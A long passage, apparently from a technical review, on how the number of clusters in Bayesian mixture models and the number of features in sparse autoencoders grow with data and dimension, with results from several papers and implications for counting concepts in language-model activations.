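The theorems so far keep the dimension fixed and let the number of items grow. In *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020) instead keep the number of items fixed and let the dimension grow. They found conditions under which the posterior puts all its probability on one of two useless answers as the dimension grows: either every item is in the same cluster, or every item has its own. This happens regardless of the true groups in the data, and whether the prior is a Dirichlet process, a Pitman–Yor process or a mixture of finite mixtures, provided that it gives every partition a positive probability.

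The prior has so little influence because its odds don't depend on the dimension, while each added dimension can multiply the odds from the data. If each dimension multiplies the odds of a split by 1.01, 2,304 dimensions multiply them by about 9 billion. A factor of 0.99 per dimension would instead divide them by about 11 billion.

For Gaussian components, Chandra and colleagues worked out one case of each kind:

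- If every cluster has its own full covariance with a standard conjugate prior, the posterior puts all the items in one cluster. Each extra cluster adds so many parameters that the model avoids having more than one.
- If all clusters share one covariance, the posterior gives every item its own cluster. In this case the prior also expects the variance in each dimension to shrink as dimensions are added, so the result may not hold for every shared covariance.

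Both cases require the items to be linearly independent, so there can be no more items than dimensions. A fit to millions of activation vectors far exceeds this limit, but clustering the few hundred inputs that most strongly activate one neuron stays well within it. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that the problem can appear quickly as the dimension rises.

Ignoring correlations between dimensions has a similar effect. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues, 2025) studies curves measured at many points, where errors at neighbouring points tend to be in the same direction. Most models treat these errors as independent. Suppose a curve lies one standard deviation above its cluster's mean at all 64 points. If the errors always move together, this is a single ordinary deviation, which lowers the density by a factor of 1.6 from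 its peak. A model with independent errors treats it as 64 separate deviations and lowers the density by a factor of about 80 trillion, which makes the model much more likely to put the curve in a new cluster.

Iwashige and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the signal and noise, a model that wrongly assumes independent errors becomes infinitely more likely than the correct model to open a new cluster as the number of points grows. They then simulated 80 curves from two groups, with 8 to 64 points per curve. When the errors were independent, every method found two clusters. When the errors were correlated, the models that assumed independence found far too many, and replacing the Dirichlet process with a Pitman–Yor process did not help. A Dirichlet process mixture that also modelled the correlation found about two. At 64 points per curve, the simpler model was barely faster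 (50 seconds against 53) because it had so many clusters to process.

### How large the errors are in practice

We can't use theorems about infinite data to work out how wrong a count will be for a particular dataset. Chaumeny and colleagues simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points each from four Gaussians in two dimensions, one of which had 1 per cent of the points. With full covariances, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to find a few small extra clusters. Summarising the sampled partitions with variation of information removed these extra clusters and gave four clusters for all 50 datasets.

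A model with diagonal covariances could not represent one of the four Gaussians. Most summaries then had seven clusters, and in the one example examined, four components covered that Gaussian. The mixture of finite mixtures had the same problem. Variation of information could not remove the extra clusters, because they were neither small nor unstable.

The mouse cells, with seven known types, gave similar results. The summaries in the table use variation of information. The last column shows how well the summaries agree with the known types, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

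| Covariance | Prior | Most probable number | Clusters in summary | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Mixture of finite mixtures | 8 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Full | Dirichlet process | 8 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Diagonal | Mixture of finite mixtures | 16 | 14 | 0.33 |
| Diagonal | Dirichlet process | 18 | 15 | 0.35 |

The most probable number of clusters changed by at most two when the prior was changed, and by eight or ten when the covariance was changed. Component shape is therefore likely to matter much more for activation vectors than the choice between these two priors.

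The number of clusters roughly doubled, but agreement with the cell types fell only slightly. The diagonal model mostly split the full model's clusters into smaller ones, so a biologist could still interpret them. Similarly, each cluster of activation vectors could have a clear meaning even if there were twice as many clusters as a better-fitting shape would give. However, these data had at most ten dimensions, and Chaumeny and colleagues only tested components that were too simple, not ones from an entirely different family.

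### Remedies and what they assume

For high-dimensional data, Chandra and colleagues propose clustering in a latent space. Their model describes each vector as

y = Λη + noise,

where η is a short list of hidden coordinates and Λ is a matrix that maps them to the full space. The clusters are Gaussians in the space of η, and all of them use the same Λ. They set the number of coordinates to the smallest number of principal components that explain at least 95 per cent of the variance. As the dimension of y grows, each vector gives more information about its η, and under further conditions the clustering approaches what we would get if we could observe η directly.

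Clustering in a latent space assumes that all the clusters lie near one low-dimensional plane, which superposition makes doubtful for activation vectors. Massive activations could also take up most of the latent coordinates, as they can with PCA. And if the clusters aren't Gaussian in the latent space, their number can still grow without limit as the data grow.

A simpler approach is to merge the small extra clusters in each sampled partition. Chaumeny and colleagues describe an algorithm by Guha and others that does this and provably recovers the true number of components. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends this result to more general models. The algorithm needs a threshold for what counts as small, which depends on how fast the posterior approaches the truth in that model. If the threshold were near 1/√n of the sample, merging would remove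 every concept with fewer than about 10,000 vectors from a sample of 100 million. Merging small clusters also doesn't help when the extra clusters are large, as with the diagonal covariances.

A robust posterior allows for the model being slightly wrong. One version raises the likelihood to the power *a*/(*a* + *n*), so that *n* vectors never count as more evidence than *a* vectors normally would. With *a* = 10,000, the number of arcs on the ring would stay near 30 however many vectors we added. That number depends on *a*, so the researcher has to decide how large a departure from the model to ignore. Still, Miller and Harrison think that some robustness of this kind is essential for counting components in real data.

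To avoid creating too many clusters, Iwashige and colleagues model the correlations. They proved that the excess of new clusters disappears if the assumed covariance is very close to the true one. To save computation, they let only nearby points on a curve be correlated, which cut the time at 64 points to 31 seconds. This shortcut doesn't carry over to activation vectors because neurons have no natural order. A covariance with a few main directions, like those in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, would be a closer analogue for activations.

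*Vertical Consensus Inference for High-Dimensional Random Partition* (Nguyen, Ni and Mueller, 2026) uses a consensus method instead. It splits the dimensions into small sets and clusters all the items separately on each set. It then looks for a distribution over partitions that is close, on average, to the results across the sets. It gives little weight to sets where all the items fall in one cluster or each item forms its own.

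One test added 18 dimensions of noise to a two-dimensional dataset on a geyser's eruptions, then used variation of information to measure how far each result was from a fit to the original two dimensions. Clustering all 20 dimensions together gave a distance of 0.946, and the weighted consensus gave 0.003. With equal weights, the consensus gave 0.885, so nearly all of the improvement came from the weights.

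A harder test used 800 cells of ten types, with 25,348 genes. Clustering on all the genes gave an average distance of 2.3026 from the known types. If the ten types were equally common, putting every cell in one cluster would give the same distance, the natural logarithm of 10. So the fit had probably collapsed into one cluster, as Chandra and colleagues predict. The consensus reduced the distance to between 1.55 and 1.78, depending on the weights, and the weights that did best on the geyser data were not the best here. Clustering on just one of the 100 sets of genes gave 1.19.

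The method assumes that small sets of dimensions show much the same groups as the full set. That makes sense for genes, because many of them can identify a cell type on their own. In an activation vector, a concept's direction may be spread thinly over thousands of neurons, so no small set would show it clearly. Rotating the activation space would also change the sets, and possibly the number of clusters reported.

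### Checking whether a count holds

Because every remedy depends on assumptions that are hard to verify, it makes sense to refit the model under different settings and see whether the count changes. Four settings matter most:

- **Sample size.** Fit the model to 10,000, 100,000 and a million vectors, adding whole texts at random so that the kind of text stays the same. With α = 1, the prior mean rises by about 2.3 clusters for each tenfold increase. A much faster rise suggests components of the wrong shape, combinations of concepts or a long tail of rare concepts.
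- **Concentration parameter.** Try values of α that differ by a factor of ten or more, and a mixture of finite mixtures as well. For a million vectors, the prior mean rises from 14 to 116 when α rises from 1 to 10. If the fitted count rises nearly as much, the data have little influence on it.
- **Dimension.** Keep 16, 32, 64 and 128 principal components in turn. Some change is reasonable, because a discarded direction may separate real groups. A fall to one cluster, or a rise to nearly as many clusters as vectors, suggests that the model has failed.
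- **Component family.** Compare full and diagonal covariances, and Gaussian with t-distributed components, on the same vectors. Given the results on the mouse cells, this is the check that a count seems most likely to fail.

A count can also be stable because of the model's settings rather than the data. It may have reached the cap on the number of clusters, or a large fixed concentration parameter α may be holding it near the prior mean. Some variation between runs is normal, so each setting needs several random starts, all summarized the same way.

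Simulated data can help explain why the count keeps rising as the sample grows. The researcher draws new vectors from the fitted mixture, whose number of components is known, and fits the model again at each sample size. If the count stays near the known number for the simulated vectors but keeps rising for the real ones, the prior and the fitting method are probably not the cause. The real vectors must then differ from the model in some way, such as the shape of their clusters or how new combinations of concepts appear.

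If the count still depends on a setting that the data can't decide, the researcher should report it for each value of that setting.

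## How feature counts grow in sparse dictionaries, and how that compares

A sparse dictionary needs only twenty entries to represent twenty concepts, while clustering could need a million clusters to represent their combinations. Researchers use "the number of features" for three quantities: how many features a layer could store (its capacity), how many entries an SAE has (its width), and how many different features appear as the sample of text grows.

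### How many features would fit

Garg and colleagues' capacity result gives a width of order k² log m for m features with at most k active at once. It assumes that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions and that feature strengths lie in a bounded range. It also requires that each feature be recoverable from a weighted sum of the neurons to within an error ε on every possible input.

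The construction gives each feature a random direction. If any two directions overlap by at most ε/k, then k active features add at most ε to the reading of any other feature. By a standard bound, d dimensions can hold about exp(dε²/4k²) such directions. The table uses the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B and sets ε to 0.5, which is just small enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an inactive one.

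| Active features (k) | Features that fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 million |
| 4 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 320 |

With five active features, random directions guarantee room for fewer features than 2,304 perpendicular directions would. SAEs for language models often have a hundred or more active features per token, so this construction guarantees no superposition in such a layer. Garg and colleagues also proved that any linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so better-chosen directions would not help much. Adding a bias and an activation function like those in an SAE's encoder would not help much either.

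These results are for the worst combination of active features. Random overlaps partly cancel, so with 100 active features of strength 1 the typical error would be only about √100/48 ≈ 0.21. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features to explain the whole vector needs a width of only order k log(m/k). A layer's capacity therefore depends heavily on how the features are read and how accurate the reading must be. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity, none of which is an estimate of how many features a trained layer actually uses.

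### What a wider dictionary finds

Widening an SAE usually increases the number of live features (those that ever fire), but by less than the increase in width. The table gives the share of dead features that Templeton and colleagues found in their sample of 10 million tokens, and the last column is calculated from that share.

| Width | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
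| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

From each of the three dictionaries to the next larger one, the number of live features rises roughly as the 0.7th power of the width, so doubling the width adds about 60 per cent. Three dictionaries are too few to establish a law, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to leave fewer dead features. The count also depends on the sample size, because a feature that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens and being counted as dead.

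The extra features in a larger dictionary tend to be for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues report, as one of their main results, that the dictionary size needed to capture a concept is systematically related to how often the concept occurs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers a simple model of this, in which every concept is either on or off. Each time a concept occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary leaves it out, or a smaller sparsity penalty if the dictionary includes it. The best dictionary with N features then covers the N most common concepts.

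If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−s), the dictionary width needed to capture a concept of frequency p is proportional to p^(−1/s). Under Zipf's law, where s = 1, capturing a concept half as common requires a dictionary twice as wide.

We can't measure s for concepts directly, but we can rank SAE features by how often they fire. For two Gemma SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found slopes that correspond to s values of 0.57 and 0.74. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports values between 1.00 and 1.20 in the middle of the range, with a sharper drop among the rarest features. With these values, an SAE would need to be 1.8 to 3.4 times as wide to capture concepts half as common. An s below 1 can't hold for an unlimited number of features, because the average number of active features per token would then be infinite.

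An SAE can keep lowering its loss on a curved concept, such as colour, by covering the curve with more and more features, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. Suppose the loss on a curved concept falls as n^(−β) when n features cover it. If s is greater than 1 + β, the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+β)/s) instead of in proportion to the dictionary size N. In a simulation with s = 1.5 and a single curved concept, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

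Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. They say their Gemma slopes suggest an s of about 1.5 to 1.7, but this seems to be a slip, since by their formula the slope gives s directly. That would make s 0.57 and 0.74, which would rule out this kind of growth for any positive β. With an s of 1.2 and a β of 0.05, which they measured on artificial hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the effect would be mild. Going from 1 million to 100 million features would multiply the number of concepts by 56 instead of 100.

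The number of features also depends on the concept's shape. In artificial data where a concept's strength varied as well as its position on the curve, SAEs stopped improving at about two features per dimension. But Shi and colleagues cite a study of Llama-3.1-8B by Bhalla and others, in which five SAE designs levelled off only when the number of features was far greater than the number of dimensions each curve occupied. So in real language models, a curved concept can probably add many features to the count.

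### When broad features split

Feature splitting can also raise the count. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples in which broad features for punctuation and cars split into narrow ones for commas and particular makes of car.

Some of these splits correspond to distinctions that the network makes, but features can also split when the data has no further structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others on data from two spherical Gaussians in 100 dimensions. For every sparsity penalty up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two features, and more data would not have changed this.

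A Dirichlet process mixture of spherical Gaussians would do much better on these data, because its components have the right shape. So clustering overcounts concepts when vectors are sums of concepts, as sparse dictionaries assume, and a sparse dictionary overcounts them when vectors form separate clouds, as clustering assumes.

Absorption, which is related to splitting, changes what a feature covers. Suppose one feature represents words beginning with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but sparsity favors fewer active features. The SAE can rebuild the same vector with one active feature instead of two by including the S direction in the "short" feature and leaving the general S feature inactive. Chanin and others, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this in Gemma-2-2B. The number of features stays the same, but the general S feature now means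 something like "begins with S, except in certain words".

A narrow dictionary may instead merge concepts that often occur together into one feature. Ideally, we would choose a width between these extremes by comparing the features with concepts that people have labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tried this on vectors from image networks. Wider dictionaries scored higher even without training, apparently because they offered more features to match, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary. After this correction, one type of SAE matched the labels best at 512 features, while another was still improving at 2,048. The best width therefore depended on the type of SAE as well as on the data.

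A dictionary can level off without having found everything. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a calculation in which features compete to explain the vector. BeFOND's features kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other methods largely stopped improving. A researcher with only the older methods could have wrongly concluded that the network had nothing more to find.

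### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds features that belong to the network, retraining it from different random weights should give the same ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the features from two runs of a standard SAE sometimes overlapped by as little as 30 per cent. Together with splitting, this inconsistency is the main evidence that SAEs have no natural set of features, and so no natural number of them.

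Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They use a theorem from dictionary learning to argue that two dictionaries must match, apart from the order and scale of their features, if both rebuild sufficiently varied data perfectly with exactly k active features. The theorem also requires that different sets of feature strengths never give the same vector. It suits a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input. On artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, the features of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. On a language model, the features from two runs of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of about 0.80.

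In the artificial test, however, the SAE had exactly 16 features and the correct value of k. Nobody knows the right value of either for a language model, and k can greatly affect how many features reappear across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share that reappeared after training on a billion tokens. It was about 64 per cent with k = 64 and 56 per cent with k = 128, but close to zero with k = 256. For the two smaller values of k, the share generally rose with more training data.

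In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Rebuilding the vectors and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features, those likely to reappear. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they occupied much the same subspaces in every run.

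We would expect this if several related meanings share a plane with no preferred directions. Different runs may then describe the plane with different sets of features. The number of dimensions in such a subspace may be reproducible even when the features aren't. Counting dimensions instead of directions would make the total more stable, but a dimension needn't correspond to a concept that anyone can name.

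### The case for atomic features

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the units are real and that small dictionaries find the most common ones first. They suppose that a network builds its vectors from a fixed set of atoms, with a limited number active at once. Under further conditions on the data, they prove what they call the recovery principle, which states that a dictionary of size m recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m-th most common.

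The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If frequency falls as i^(−s) with s above 1, the number of atoms certain to appear grows with dictionary width m at least as fast as m^(1−1/s). With s = 1.2, the bound is m^(1/6), so a dictionary must be 64 times as wide to guarantee twice as many atoms. With s at or below 1, this argument doesn't guarantee any growth. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that dictionaries recovered a much larger proportion of atoms in simulations, and they suspect the theorem could be stronger.

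The better evidence comes from their experiments. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of features for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for the Nemotron model had a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Chance matches this close are extremely unlikely in thousands of dimensions, so Gemini seems to have at least about 3,000 features that don't depend on the dictionary width.

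Some features also had matches when the researchers trained on different collections of text, but the share was lower, between 26 and 59 per cent. For PCA directions, the share was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent.

The theory also offers an explanation of splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, the best choice is a blend that fires on all pets. With room for two, the best choices are "dog plus pet" and "cat plus pet", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, the dictionary can have one feature for each atom, and the general feature returns.

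Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found this pattern for a feature that responds to text beginning with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of examples on which the general feature fired.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionaries had separate features for the two-letter beginnings as well. But the dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest ones. Much of the apparent splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features rather than from having too many dictionary entries.

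The larger sparse dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. A dictionary can include features for music, jazz and John Coltrane at once, and a text about Coltrane can activate all three. In k-means, each vector can belong to only one cluster, so the clusters get smaller as their number rises, and a single partition can capture only one of these levels.

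The two views conflict less than they seem to, because common features can be stable while rare ones are not. In the embedding models, more common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries. But frequency only partly explains which features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, frequency alone scored 0.61 at predicting whether a feature would reappear, where 0.5 is chance. Six measurements from a single training run raised the score to 0.87.

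It is harder to resolve the disagreement about how many features, k, should be active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg attribute feature splitting to a k that is too low, but in the experiments with different seeds, almost no features were stable when k was largest. Both could be right if the correct k lies in between. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries mix concepts when k is too low and converge to other poor solutions when it is too high. The best k may also differ between embedding models and the layers of a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have not yet tested their theory on those layers.

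Even if the atoms exist, we don't know how many there are. Features for the labelled categories were still most accurate at the two largest widths, so there was no sign that the dictionary already included every atom.

### A test of whether the count levels off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether a feature count levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three puzzles, each of which involved deciding whether four bits contained an odd number of ones. The known structure of these puzzles limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 features, and the sparsity penalty from 0.01 to 10.

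With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off, although the strongest penalty suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing at every width tested, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. So an SAE's feature count can level off, but only with a suitable choice of penalty, much as the number of clusters in DP-means depends on the choice of distance threshold.

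The count in this test was not the number of live features. Bereska and colleagues first calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, then the "effective" number of features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is insensitive to rare features. Ten equally active features give F = 10, but if one feature has 90 per cent of the activation and ten others have 1 per cent each, F is only 1.7. If the i-th feature's share were proportional to 1/i², even an infinite list of features would give an F of about 5.1, so a plateau in F doesn't mean that no further features exist.

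In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 SAE features were active but the effective number was 5,600. The effective number stopped changing after about 20,000 samples. This stability suits a measure of how heavily a layer uses superposition, but the effective number would be a poor way to look for a rare feature connected with deception. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only counts from the same SAE settings.

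### The Indian buffet process

For feature allocations, the fair comparison with the Chinese restaurant process is its counterpart, the Indian buffet process. Customers stand for items and dishes for features. *A non-parametric conditional factor regression model for high-dimensional input and response* (2013) describes the rule. Customer n

- takes each dish that m earlier customers have tried with probability m/n, and
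- also takes some new dishes, whose number follows a Poisson distribution with mean α/n.

The first customer therefore takes α dishes on average. Suppose that α = 2 and six of the first nine customers took a particular dish. The tenth customer takes that dish with probability 0.6, regardless of which other dishes they take, and tries 0.2 new dishes on average.

Adding up the new dishes gives an expected total of

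α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which is α times the n-th harmonic number. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) notes that the total follows a Poisson distribution with this mean, and that the number of features per item is Poisson with mean α. The harmonic number is also the expected number of groups under the Chinese restaurant process with a concentration parameter of 1. So under the basic versions of both priors, the count grows logarithmically with the data. The growth rate is not what distinguishes clusters from features.

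The basic Indian buffet process is a poor match for a language model because a single parameter, α, sets both the number of features per item and the total. With 300 features per token, it predicts about 5,000 features in 10 million tokens, whereas Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million live features.

A second parameter, b, allows the number of features per token and the total number of features to be set separately. Customer n then takes a dish that m earlier customers have taken with probability m/(b + n − 1), and takes a Poisson number of new dishes with mean αb/(b + n − 1). The expected total is α times the expected number of groups in a Chinese restaurant process with concentration b. A power-law version adds a discount d, and its expected total is α times the expected number of groups in the corresponding Pitman–Yor process. The table uses 300 features per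 token for each version, with b and d chosen to give about 12 million features at 10 million tokens.

| Prior | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5,000 | 6,400 |
| Two parameters, b = 5,300 | 12 million | 19 million |
| Power law, d = 0.65 and no second parameter | 12 million | 240 million |

The last two priors agree at the first sample size but differ twelvefold at the second. A single count of live features therefore can't show whether the growth is logarithmic or follows a power law. A larger sample with the same SAE can't show this either, because the SAE's 34 million entries limit the count whatever the text contains.

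Firing frequencies give some indirect evidence. Under the basic process, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls roughly geometrically with i. Under the power-law version, it falls as i^(−1/d), which is closer to what *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports for the middle range of features. The slopes there would imply a d between about 0.83 and 1. But the drop among the rarest features doesn't fit a power law. Either there are fewer rare concepts than the power law predicts, or SAEs get too few examples to learn them.

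### Dictionaries that infer their own size

The Indian buffet process can replace the fixed width of a dictionary. *Flexible Modeling of Latent Task Structures in Multitask Learning* (2012) gives the usual model,

x = Λ(s ⊙ z) + noise.

The columns of Λ are the feature directions. Each entry of z is 1 if its feature is active and 0 if not, s holds the feature strengths, and ⊙ multiplies z and s entry by entry. This is close to the formula for an SAE's reconstruction, except that the prior on z allows any number of columns. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) uses the same prior in a model where the hidden features affect the data through nonlinear functions. A sampler infers the number of hidden dimensions from the data.

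These models have worked on far smaller problems than a language model's activations, and no published SAE seems to use such a prior. For each of millions of vectors, the sampler would have to reconsider which of possibly millions of features are active, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all the feature strengths in one step.

The closest example in a neural network may be the method of Liang, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor & Transform*. They wanted to compress the table of vectors that a network stores for its vocabulary, so they represented each word as a sparse sum of shared "anchor" vectors. Starting from an Indian buffet prior, they let the noise shrink to zero, as in the derivation of DP-means. The quantity to minimise becomes

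prediction loss + λ₂ × (number of non-zero weights) + (λ₁ − λ₂) × K,

where K is the number of anchors. The method starts with ten anchors and adds or removes some after each pass through the data.

The last term adds a penalty for each dictionary entry, just as DP-means adds a penalty λ for each cluster. The researcher sets this penalty instead of choosing the dictionary size directly, and Liang and colleagues vary it to get dictionaries of different sizes.

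A fixed penalty per feature would also make an activation dictionary grow with the data. Suppose that including a concept lowers the loss by Δ each time the concept occurs. Over n vectors, including a concept of frequency p lowers the total loss by npΔ, so it is worth including if npΔ exceeds the penalty. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−s), the number of concepts worth including grows as n^(1/s). With s = 1.2, a hundred times as much data would give about 46 times as many features. Averaging the loss over the vectors instead of summing it would stop this growth, but the number of features would then depend on the penalty even with unlimited data.

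A researcher using a dictionary that infers its size would therefore have to decide how much the fit must improve to justify another unit, much as with a Dirichlet process mixture. The table compares both with an ordinary SAE.

| | Dirichlet process mixture | Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary with an Indian buffet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the count | The data, the assumed cluster shape, the prior and the fitting method | The width, then the sparsity setting and the training | The data, the assumed noise, and the prior or price per feature |
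| How it grows with data | Logarithmically under the prior, often faster if the cluster shape is wrong | Live features increase up to the width at most | Logarithmically or as a power law under the prior, depending on the version |
| What one unit means | A region of activation space, often for a combination of concepts; each vector belongs to one | A direction that many vectors share; each vector has several | A direction, as in an SAE |
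| What inflates it | Combinations of concepts, curves, heavy tails and small extra clusters | Splitting and the tiling of curves | Probably curves and noise of the wrong shape, though nobody seems to have tested this on activations |
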